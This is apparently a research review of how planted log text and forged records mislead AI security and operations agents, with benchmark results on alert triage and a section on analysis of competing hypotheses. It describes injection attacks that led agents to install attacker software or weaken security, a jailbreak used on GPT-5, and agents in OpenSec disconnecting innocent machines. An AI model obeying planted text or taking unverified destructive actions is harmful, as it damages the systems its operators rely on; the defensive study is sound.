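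The outsider had no password or knowledge of the system's internals and could only send requests to its public web pages. When some requests failed, the system copied parts of them into its error logs. The outsider used this to plant text that gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and a matching fix that would weaken the system's security.

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agents, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that includes a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The planted remedy was to install software from the attacker's source, return to an older version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times and counted a run as a success for the attacker if the agent's remedy matched the planted one. Another model judged the matches, and a manual check of 20 runs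 found no mistakes.

| What varied | Runs in which the agent adopted the planted remedy |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Remedy | Older version 93%, attacker's software 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The planted text worked in 90% of runs overall. Pasquini and colleagues sorted 20 failed runs by cause, although a 90% rate implies 18. The text never reached the agent in nine of them, the agent disregarded some or all of it in seven, and the agent recognised an attack in only four. The text therefore worked in about 94% of the runs where it reached the agent.

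The outsider's failed requests set off an alert, which required more than 100 errors in a minute, and the agent then had to explain those errors. The right answer was that someone was sending bad requests. The applications had no real fault, so the 90% doesn't measure how often an agent would blame a planted cause instead of a real fault. In a longer version of the paper from 2025, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that planted telemetry could also make an agent miss a real incident, but they didn't test this.

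In a further test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert. Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to mislead, still adopted the planted remedy in 11 of 15 runs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both old now, and GPT-4.1 did better, so current models may do better still.

### True details around a false cause

In one run that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the agent, Flash with GPT-4o, checked network errors, lost data packets and memory use before it opened the web server's log and found the planted text. After one more query, it reported the planted cause and remedy as its own findings. It also looked up and reported the exact version of the server software, which the planted text hadn't mentioned. The agents often added details like this.

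A reviewer who checks the version number will find it correct. But the server runs that version whether or not it caused the errors, so under the odds rule the number shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the cause. It probably does anyway, because an outsider couldn't easily have known the number, and its presence suggests that the agent investigated the cause. Pasquini and colleagues worry that such reports would get past human reviewers, though they didn't test any reviewers.

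The planted text in this run blamed the server's outdated encryption for a wave of "page not found" errors. General knowledge was enough to refute this, because a server can only send that reply over a connection that already works. GPT-4o probably knew enough to notice the problem. Similarly, deepseek-chat accepted false assurances during code audits that it could refute when asked to check them.

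### Whether a suggested remedy is an instruction

The planted text makes a false claim about the cause, but it also gives a remedy, which tells the reader what to do. Breitinger and colleagues classify planted text by its effect on the reader, and by that standard this case looks more like a false claim than an injection. The operator had asked the agent for a remedy, so the planted text didn't give it a new task but led it to a wrong answer.

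Pasquini and colleagues ran a comparison that partly supports this reading. They kept the harmful remedy but replaced the false cause with ten standard openings from prompt injection attacks. They tried each opening three times in the easiest setting for the attacker, the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, and every attempt failed. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of cases and ignored it in 42.9%. Among detectors for injected instructions, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's PromptGuard 2 flagged none of the texts with a false cause, and DataSentinel flagged 15%.

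However, the ten openings were generic, and most had nothing to do with a failing server, so they may have failed because they looked like attacks rather than because they lacked a cause. The researchers also didn't test the cause without the remedy. An agent that believed only the cause would have had to choose its own repair, and might have chosen a harmless one, such as an update from the official source. Some of the planted texts were also labeled as solutions, which brings them closer to addressing the reader directly.

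The case is therefore borderline. The text seems to work by being believed, but it also specifies the action to take, so the 90% does not estimate how often a claim alone would mislead an agent. A security log could contain the same mixture if a forged maintenance record included a note that nobody needed to follow up the login.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes any text an outsider could have written, without checking whether it is false or contains an instruction. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends harmless marker text through every public input and searches the telemetry for it. Wherever the marker appears, the defence builds a template that separates the outsider's text from the parts the system filled in.

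When the agent later requests a log, the defence replaces the outsider's text with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still count how often a visitor or address recurs. The original log stays intact for human analysts. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded.

They also measured how well Flash with GPT-4.1 diagnosed ordinary faults with and without the defence, using 12 tasks and three runs of each. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it, which is too little data to rule out a real loss. The agent failed every run of five of the tasks even without the defence, so the defence could not lower its score on those. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and neither depends much on what visitors typed.

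Security investigations often depend on text supplied by outsiders. The web address that an intruder requested or the username that they guessed may be the best evidence of what they were trying to do, so removing this text would hide genuine traces as well as protect the agent from false claims. The defence also covers only the fields that an outsider can fill. An intruder with administrator rights can forge a whole maintenance record, and the template would treat every part of it as trustworthy.

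### The rhinoceros photographs

A seized disk has no such division into trusted and untrusted fields, because the suspect could have written all of it. For their first demonstration, Breitinger and colleagues prepared a disk image with two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note that imitated the output of an automatic picture classifier. The note identified the animals as triceratops and told the reader to disregard the earlier label.

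The researchers asked gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, whether the case data contained any pictures classified as rhinos. The model used Autopsy, a forensic program, through a connector that let it search and read files but not change them. It answered that no pictures were currently classified as rhinos and said the note had replaced the label.

The model can process images, but it could not see the photographs because the connector returned every file as text. It had only the file names, the old label and the note. When the researchers added a tool that delivered the images, the model pointed out that the note contradicted the photographs. This fix worked for one of the two models they tried it on.

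The reported result is a single run, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. If the note misled the model only 5% of the time, one run in 20 would still produce this result. The researchers had also tried other texts while developing the attack. The attack worked on two other small models, but the researchers give no counts. In many attempts, the model never opened the note or never found the pictures. Larger models were misled less often.

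The run also can't show whether the model believed the note or obeyed it, because the note combined a false claim with a directive. The question was about how someone had classified the pictures, not which animals they showed, so "none are currently classified as rhinos" could be a fair description of a label that had changed. The model also named the photographs and the note in its answer, so an examiner could have opened the files and seen the animals. Breitinger and colleagues count an error as a successful attack unless the model gives a warning that leads the examiner to it. The model mentioned the note as an explanation, not as a warning, so it is debatable whether the run meets their standard.

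The experiment is more useful as an example of evidence that an agent can't reach. The photographs would have settled the question, but the model did not have them. An agent could reduce this risk by listing the relevant files whose contents it could not examine.

### A decoy whose visitors write part of the evidence

In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) set up a decoy storage folder in Amazon's cloud, with invented files and a name that suggests company finances. No employee has a reason to open it, so any access is suspicious. When someone opens it, the system groups the related log entries, and an agent looks up the account's history and permissions and writes a report.

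The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten staged intrusions. In the tenth, the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then downloaded one. The agent treated the two steps as unrelated incidents, although every record was genuine.

The design requires every name, time, object and number in the report to follow from something the agent observed, and the researchers found no violation in the ten reports. This rule guards against details the model makes up, but a planted record passes because the agent did observe it. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that fabricated signs of an attack could reach an analyst with the authority of a system whose other statements are well supported. In their comparison with earlier systems, they list their own handling of untrusted telemetry as "Identified, not yet mitigated".

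Manivannan and Alharthi divide log fields much as Pasquini and colleagues do. Amazon determines the time, source address and account of each request, while the visitor chooses the file names and the text that identifies their software. The system already uses only Amazon's fields to group entries. Manivannan and Alharthi propose to shorten the visitor's text, mark it clearly as data and keep it in the report, because omitting evidence would also be a failure. This avoids the main drawback of AIOpsShield, but it would not stop the model from believing a false file name.

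The tests they propose have the same gap. They would place instructions in the visitor's fields and record whether the text appears in the report, whether the model acts on it, and whether the model makes an unintended tool call. A test for planted evidence would also have to record whether the report's conclusion changed, and the existing evaluation provides no baseline for that. The researchers scored the reports themselves, tested no simpler system, and left placeholders where the model names should be.

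### What a test of a pure claim would need

A better experiment would give the same agent several versions of one intrusion. In each version, an intruder has copied files from a server, and the copying appears in at least one record the intruder could not tamper with.

| Version | What the experimenters add to the logs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | No record | How often the agent goes wrong unaided |
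| Neutral record | A genuine maintenance record for another server | The effect of one more relevant-looking record |
| Claim only | A forged maintenance record for this server | The effect of a false explanation |
| Remedy only | A suggestion to close the alert, with no explanation | The effect of a suggested action |
| Both | The forged record with the suggestion | The mixture in the telemetry study |

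The first version is an important control because fault-finding agents make mistakes without any attacker. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an agent blamed an advertising service that always produced a lot of errors, and it never reached the real fault in the database. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that another agent often skipped files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. Pasquini and colleagues had less need of this control because an agent is unlikely to arrive at the attacker's exact remedy by chance. The control matters more for an agent that triages alerts, which can easily decide by itself that an intrusion is harmless.

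Comparing false evidence with real evidence also matters. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models on questions they had no way to answer, giving them a panel of real evidence, an entirely invented panel or no panel. Compared with no panel, the real panel made models commit to an answer 13.2 percentage points more often, and the invented one 12.3 points more often. The three Claude models committed in 40.3% of cases with either panel and 1.4% without one. Testing only the invented panel would have made the effect seem specific to fabricated evidence.

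More runs let the experiment detect smaller effects. Suppose the agent wrongly closes the case in 15% of runs with the neutral record and 45% of runs with the forged one. With 50 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 30-point difference would be about 17 points, so the experiment could detect an effect this large but not a small one.

The forged record in the claim-only version should contain no recommendation, no verdict on the case and no words addressed to the reader. Passing an injection detector wouldn't prove that the record is a pure claim, since the texts in the telemetry study passed too. The experimenters should also run the case with and without access to the record that contradicts the forgery, as Breitinger and colleagues did with the photographs.

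Scoring only the final verdict would miss some of the damage. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o-mini summarise logs containing planted text. With no defence, their most effective strategy distorted 96% of the summaries. The distorted summaries left the attack out or described it in milder terms, but none explicitly called the activity benign. A second score should therefore check whether an agent's report mentions the intrusion and the record that contradicts the forgery.

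## Alert triage and incident response agents

An intruder can plant a harmless explanation to make a security agent dismiss a real attack, or a false alarm to make it overreact. Which trick works better probably depends on how the agent errs when nobody is deceiving it. Studies from 2026 found errors in both directions. Agents that had to search for evidence dismissed many real attacks, several models that received the logs directly mistook ordinary activity for attacks, and agents that could shut down computers and accounts often shut down the wrong ones.

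### One attack, with and without an investigation

Eilertsen and colleagues measured what their investigation workflow adds to a model's own judgment. They first gave four models only the alert text and a short overview of the network log, and asked for a verdict. They then ran the full workflow, with its queries and summary. They used 30 minutes of logs from a web server under attack and 30 minutes from the same server in a quiet period, and ran each combination 100 times. Each cell shows the percentage of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

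| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, full workflow | Quiet period, overview only | Quiet period, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

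With only the overview, no model ever called the attack malicious. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models wrongly classified it as benign, but their figures show that only Gemma 3 always did so. Gemma 3 also called the quiet period benign every time. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost always answered "uncertain", which is reasonable with so little information and would have sent the alert to a person.

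The full workflow cut wrong dismissals from 136 in 400 runs to 7. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time, but it also called the quiet period uncertain every time. It did so even though it asked for a second round of queries in 98 of the 100 runs. The prompt had told the models to answer "malicious" or "benign" only when they were highly confident. A team using GPT-5-mini this way would still have to examine every harmless alert itself.

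These results come from a single attack and an invented alert, so the 100 runs measure how consistently a model solves one case. The case was also easy, because the logs contained 286 failed logins for one user and the prompt listed repeated login failures among the things to look for.

### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a larger test, ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded company logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a searchable log system of the kind security teams use. An agent received one alert at a time and had to find any other evidence itself. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 (18%) came from the attack.

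They compared five ways of organising the same model's work:

- making a few queries and answering in one pass
- choosing each query in light of the last result
- running several investigations and taking the majority verdict
- reviewing and revising its own verdict
- writing and answering checking questions before revising the verdict

All five missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They passed only 8.5% to 14.0% of all alerts to analysts, fewer than there were real attack alerts.

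The agents were especially likely to dismiss an attack alert when their searches returned no records. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts in those cases. Under the odds rule, an empty result is evidence that an alert is harmless only if an attack would probably have left something for that search to find. Suppose a search of the right machine and hour comes back empty for 90% of harmless alerts and 10% of attacks. An empty result then multiplies the odds that the alert is harmless by nine. If the agent searches the wrong hour, the search may come back empty for 90% of both, and an empty result should not change the odds. An intruder who deletes log entries would also make an empty result weaker evidence, without forging anything.

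Reviewing the verdict introduced more errors than it corrected. The approach that revised its own verdict corrected 16 errors but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones. The approach that used checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132. Tsegai and colleagues found that these reviews often reinterpreted evidence the model already had instead of fetching more. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it, though a dismissed alert may never get another look.

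Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. By their figures, only about 12 of the roughly 230 escalated alerts were harmless. The deciding agent reversed 31 proposals, all of which were wrong.

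The low error rate should be read with some caution because the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The attack alerts were also very uniform. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. These alerts recorded someone scanning a public website for weaknesses, which some security teams might consider too common to escalate. Only two alerts came from the later stage, when the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine, so the miss rates are weak evidence of how often agents would overlook an intruder who was already inside.

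### When the model receives the logs

Models missed fewer attacks in two benchmarks that gave them the relevant records directly, but some models raised many false alarms. Anand and colleagues split logs into portions of a few hundred lines or more and asked models to judge each one. On logs from a large public collection, all five models caught all five attacks in the alert-triage task, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless portions, while GPT-5 flagged 12. The scoring favours models that flag many portions, because an attack counts as caught if the model flags any portion of its log. On the researchers' own recordings, GPT-5-mini raised no false alarms in 21 harmless portions but caught only two of five attacks.

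Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, such as a scheduled task whose name referred to clearing logs. In 17, the explanations cited a sequence of events that looked suspicious. A model that distrusts a bad name may also be reassured by an innocent one, and an intruder can choose file names. The benchmark didn't test this, since none of its attacks were designed to evade a model.

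In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it, and asked whether the alert was real. The table combines their two sets of alerts.

| Model | Real attacks recognised | False alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
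| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

The three stronger models made few errors of either kind, while GPT-4o-mini treated many false alerts as real. This is the most favourable result for security agents, but the researchers had selected the relevant traffic beforehand and assumed that nobody had tampered with it. GPT-5 also refused parts of the benchmark until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results.

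In a separate set of longer investigations, the same agent often failed because it relied on obvious keywords and did not explore other lines of inquiry, which Jajodia and colleagues call shallow investigation. This was among the main causes of failure for six of the 11 models, but not for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Agents that act too soon

An incident response agent can also contain an attack, for example by disconnecting a computer. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on simulated incidents in which a second language model played the attacker. The attacker sent a deceptive email, used stolen passwords, moved to other machines and tried to steal data. The defending agent had 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, disconnect a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account and submit a report.

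Barnes used these measures, among others:

- The containment rate is the share of incidents in which the agent took at least one containment action.
- The false positive rate is the share of incidents in which at least one such action hit the wrong target.
- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that the agent took after fetching trusted evidence about the target.
- The time to first containment is the number of the step at which the agent first acted.

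| Model | Containment rate | False positive rate | Evidence-gated action rate | First containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | Step 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | Step 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | Step 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | Step 10.6 |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets too. Barnes concludes that the models could detect attacks but lacked restraint, and describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated. Most of Claude's advantage came from acting less often. When it did act, it hit at least one wrong target in 72% of incidents (45 divided by 62.5), compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Claude also waited more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 before acting, but was hardly more likely to have checked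 the target first.

The test has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained analyst with the same 15 steps would disconnect the wrong machine. Barnes lists 20 evaluation scenarios at the standard difficulty but reports results on 40. If the models were tested on each scenario twice, the results cover only 20 distinct cases. Even with 40 distinct cases, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

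Every scenario also contained planted instructions, with no clean version for comparison. Barnes counted an agent as compromised if it used a name or other text that appeared only in the planted material. Instructions written to fit the case worked best, succeeding in 15% to 25% of tests. For GPT-5.2, the rates for all three types of instruction add up to at most 32%, far below its false positive rate of 82.5%. Most of its wrong actions therefore didn't copy a target from the planted text, though the text may have made the model more likely to act on false alarms.

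An intruder could exploit this readiness to act by planting evidence against a computer the company depends on, which would lead the agent to cause the disruption itself.

### Text that claims authority

None of these studies planted a false claim without an instruction, and Pandey and Bhujang's study comes only a little closer. In one of their tests, GPT-4o-mini labelled 120 malicious log entries containing added text that an outsider could have written. Explicit instructions to ignore the evidence, and instructions disguised as encoded data, never made the model call an entry benign. Those conditions therefore also serve as a rough baseline without deception.

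Two other types of text worked. One falsely claimed that security staff had approved the entry and told the model how to label it. The other imitated the end of the log followed by an analyst's final verdict, which resembles a claim more than an order.

| Defence | Entries called benign, false approval | Entries called benign, forged verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 17% |
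| The same, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 22% |
| Fields marked, and answers limited to fixed options | 33% | 16% |

Marking the fields as untrusted data greatly reduced the effect of the false approval but did nothing against the forged verdict. Similarly, in the medical experiment by Sakib and colleagues, a filter stopped instructions but not persuasion. However, the false approval and the forged verdict both gave the model a conclusion. A forged maintenance record that only describes work, without stating a conclusion, was not tested here.

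### Why both errors occur

The studies used different models, logs and tasks, so comparing them can only suggest why some agents over-report attacks and others dismiss them. One likely factor is the amount of evidence the model receives. A model given hundreds of log lines can nearly always find something unusual, while an agent whose search fails has nothing suspicious to report. The same model might therefore over-report in Anand and colleagues' test and dismiss attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

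Results also depend on the prompt, and a prompt that corrects one model's bias can worsen another's. Anand and colleagues compared two versions of their prompts. The second described known attacker behaviour in more detail and, for some tasks, listed common harmless causes. On the data-theft task, it raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct) from 0.12 to 0.62, mostly by reducing false alarms. On alert triage, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's F1 score from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13.

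Users can also write a bias into the prompt. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant in a university's security centre that lets analysts write their own instructions for it. Some analysts there normally stop looking up outside addresses once the traffic has a harmless explanation, such as a routine software update. If they wrote this habit into the assistant's instructions, an intruder could end its search early by disguising traffic as an update.

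An agent with permission to act can also take containment actions that aren't needed. Barnes's prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have suggested that the agent should use them. During development, he also noticed that models took containment actions more often when the simulated records had realistic details about their source. The university assistant could only read data, so a bad run there only wasted an investigation.

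The costs of each error determine how sure an agent should be before it acts, and they differ between closing an alert and disconnecting a machine. Suppose that closing a real intrusion costs 950 minutes of later work, and escalating a harmless alert costs 50 minutes. The agent should escalate if

p × 950 > (1 − p) × 50

where p is the probability of an intrusion. This is true whenever p is above 5%. Now suppose that disconnecting a harmless server costs 950 minutes of lost work, as much as leaving a compromised one connected. The agent should then disconnect the server only if p is above 50%.

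An agent that used a single 20% cut-off both for calling an analyst and for disconnecting a server would make mistakes in both decisions, even if its probability estimates were perfectly accurate. In the earlier example of the maintenance record that intruders had learned to forge, the probability of intrusion was 12.2%, so the agent would wrongly close the alert. In another case, where the probability was 30%, it would disconnect a server when it should only have called an analyst.

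Barnes's benchmark gives 1 point for a correct containment action and deducts 0.5 for a wrong one, up to a limit, and 0.1 for each step. An agent trained to maximise this score would act whenever it was more than 40% sure, and at even lower confidence once its deductions for wrong actions had reached the limit. There is no penalty for letting the attacker continue, but the agent misses the points for stopping the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest incidents with wrong actions and the lowest average score of the four models.

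### People and models on the same case

No research preprint found so far describes a trial in which people and models investigated the same case with planted evidence, though journals or company reports may contain one. It is therefore unknown whether models are easier to mislead than analysts, or how long either would take to find a forgery.

The study by Banstola and colleagues comes closest to a comparison, but it included no planted evidence. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university centre for about 14 months and built the assistant there. Other experienced analysts could use it on real alerts during the last four months. The analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time.

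Reuse doesn't show that the reports were right. The analysts chose when to use the assistant and saw its findings before closing the case, so their verdicts were not independent of it. They may have accepted a wrong explanation, as the second fingerprint examiner did in confirming the Mayfield match. The time savings are also uncertain because the comparison relies on the analysts' estimates of how long manual work takes. Banstola and colleagues considered a controlled experiment impractical in a working security centre and did not run one.

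They also cite a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts working with 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that people wrote with a model's help took less effort and were easier to read. The study compared ways of describing incidents and did not compare verdicts on them.

Researchers could run the missing trial with the forged disk and memory images that Schneider and colleagues gave to professionals. One group would examine the images unaided, a model would examine them alone, and a second group would work from the model's report. The second group is needed because Banstola and colleagues found that analysts adopted the assistant mainly when they could easily check its output. A quick check against the disk would confirm a forged record that the model had copied accurately. The trial should therefore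 record how long people spent checking each report and whether they reached the right verdict.

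## Analysis of competing hypotheses and other prompts for alternative explanations

Intelligence analysts often judge evidence that an opponent may have planted, and many agencies train them to compare several explanations before choosing one. The best-known procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An operator could put the same steps in a language model's prompt.

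### The eight steps

The book's chapter on the procedure, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, starts from how analysts usually work. They pick the explanation that seems most likely and check whether the evidence supports it. If it does, they stop looking, although most of that evidence may fit other explanations equally well. ACH has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds.
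2. List the evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
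5. Try to refute each hypothesis. The likeliest is usually the hypothesis that the evidence contradicts least, even if another has more in its favour.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

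Evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, a property Heuer calls diagnosticity. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. In his example matrix, Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. He marks Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question as consistent with every hypothesis, because Saddam might say one thing and do another. For a finer analysis, he suggests writing in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true, which is the probability the odds rule uses.

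Heuer also warns against dropping the hypothesis of deception just because there is no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. He says analysts should keep it until they have disproved it, or at least searched systematically and found nothing. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that a test was near. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was hiding its preparations, and asked whether they could expect to see any evidence of them.

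### The maintenance record in a matrix

Suppose an administrator's account logs in to a server at 03:12, and the agent considers only planned maintenance and an intruder who did not alter the records. The maintenance record is consistent with the first explanation but not the second, so planned maintenance seems to be the right one. The matrix below adds another innocent explanation and an intruder who forged the evidence (C means consistent and I means inconsistent).

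| Evidence | Could an intruder on the server have written it? | Planned maintenance | Emergency repair without a ticket | Intruder who left the records alone | Intruder who planted the record and message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login from the administrator's account | No | C | C | C | C |
| Maintenance record for that hour | Yes | C | C | I | C |
| Staff message mentioning the work | Yes | C | C | I | C |
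| No entry in the separate ticketing system | No | I | C | C | C |
| Items against the hypothesis | | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The login fits all four explanations, so the agent can remove it from the comparison. The maintenance record still counts against an intruder who left the records alone, but it no longer separates innocent explanations from hostile ones. An emergency repair and a forger are now tied, so the agent needs a record that would contradict one of them. The login server's entry for the machine that the account used could do this, because an administrator doing a repair would normally use their own laptop.

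Two hypotheses can tie in the matrix and still differ in probability, because the matrix does not include prior odds. In the earlier example, where intruders had learned to forge records, 720 of the alerts with a record were harmless and about 95 came from forgers. The record is consistent with both maintenance and a forger, but maintenance was more than seven times as likely.

An intruder can also exploit the search for contradictions. Suppose the agent reads the source of the login from the server's own log, and the intruder has edited that log to show the administrator's laptop. The forged entry is inconsistent with both hostile explanations. The forger explanation, which is the true one, now has one item against it, and the emergency repair has none. Heuer says that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis, so one forged line could lead the agent to reject the true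 explanation.

Rewording the last hypothesis as "an intruder who forged whatever points to maintenance" would protect it from this. But then only records outside the intruder's reach could count against it, and it would do well in harmless cases too. To test it, the agent needs to know who could have written each item. Heuer suggests a similar optional addition to the matrix, a scale for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake each item.

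### Trials with people

Prompting for alternatives could help an investigator list more hypotheses, weigh the evidence better, or reach the right verdict more often. The first two don't guarantee the third, so researchers need to measure all three.

Lehner and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company to judge what caused a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman who rammed the gunpowder in too hard, a spark from friction, and a deliberate act by the gun captain. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The early evidence pointed to the crewman and the gun captain, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it. Half the participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the others did so only at the end.

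Average confidence that friction was the cause rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points out of 100 with ACH, and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, and both groups still considered the crewman the most likely cause. The test was weak because the groups were small and participants didn't always agree with the researchers about what the evidence showed.

ACH had a clearer effect on selective weighing, but only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis. In that group, the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.19 for the seven people who used ACH and 0.77 for the five who did not. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no significant difference.

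*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describe a trial with 50 British analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session and then used it, while the others worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each of the 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

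| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which items were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made analysts pay more attention to which evidence mattered, but it did not make them significantly more likely to choose the right tribe. Mandel and colleagues found that the group without ACH gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

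One likely reason is that ACH gives no guidance on base rates, which here were the sizes of the tribes. Applying the odds rule to the 12 facts without the sizes gives the Acanda tribe a probability of 36% and the Conda tribe 33%. But the Acanda make up only 5% of the population, and including the sizes lowers their probability to 8%. An analyst who weighed every fact perfectly but ignored the sizes would have chosen the least likely tribe. A triage agent that follows ACH could make the same mistake by ignoring the fact that most alerts are harmless.

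Counting only contradictions can also favour a hypothesis that has almost no support. Mandel and colleagues give an example with ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). One hypothesis receives 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another receives 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher under ACH because its negative ratings add up to −1 instead of −2. Only five of the 25 analysts trained in ACH followed this rule, while most of the others counted supporting evidence as well.

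*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a trial by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students. The students read about a suspect and then chose what further evidence to collect. Some learned ACH, and the others learned about cognitive bias. Both groups looked mainly for evidence that could clear the suspect, and they gave similar ratings of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix. The trial had no untrained group, so both kinds of training may have worked, or the students may not have needed either.

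Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university students and staff. The task had two hypotheses, and choosing the first indicated that a person had relied only on supporting evidence. In the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, 61.8% chose it, compared with 39.2% when the hypotheses were in rows and 67.3% when the evidence was in paragraphs. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read across than down, an explanation that would not apply to a model that receives the table as a sequence of text. When they gave the usual layout to 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets in a second study, only 19.4% relied solely on supporting evidence. The bias that ACH is meant to correct may therefore be less common among analysts than supporters of ACH assume.

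### What supporters of ACH can reply

Heuer argued that ACH improves the odds of a right answer, though he never claimed it guarantees one. He also argued that it leaves an audit trail, so that people who disagree can find exactly where. The British trial casts some doubt on the audit trail, because nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A 2017 review by Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the earlier studies were small, often lacked suitable control groups and had mixed results.

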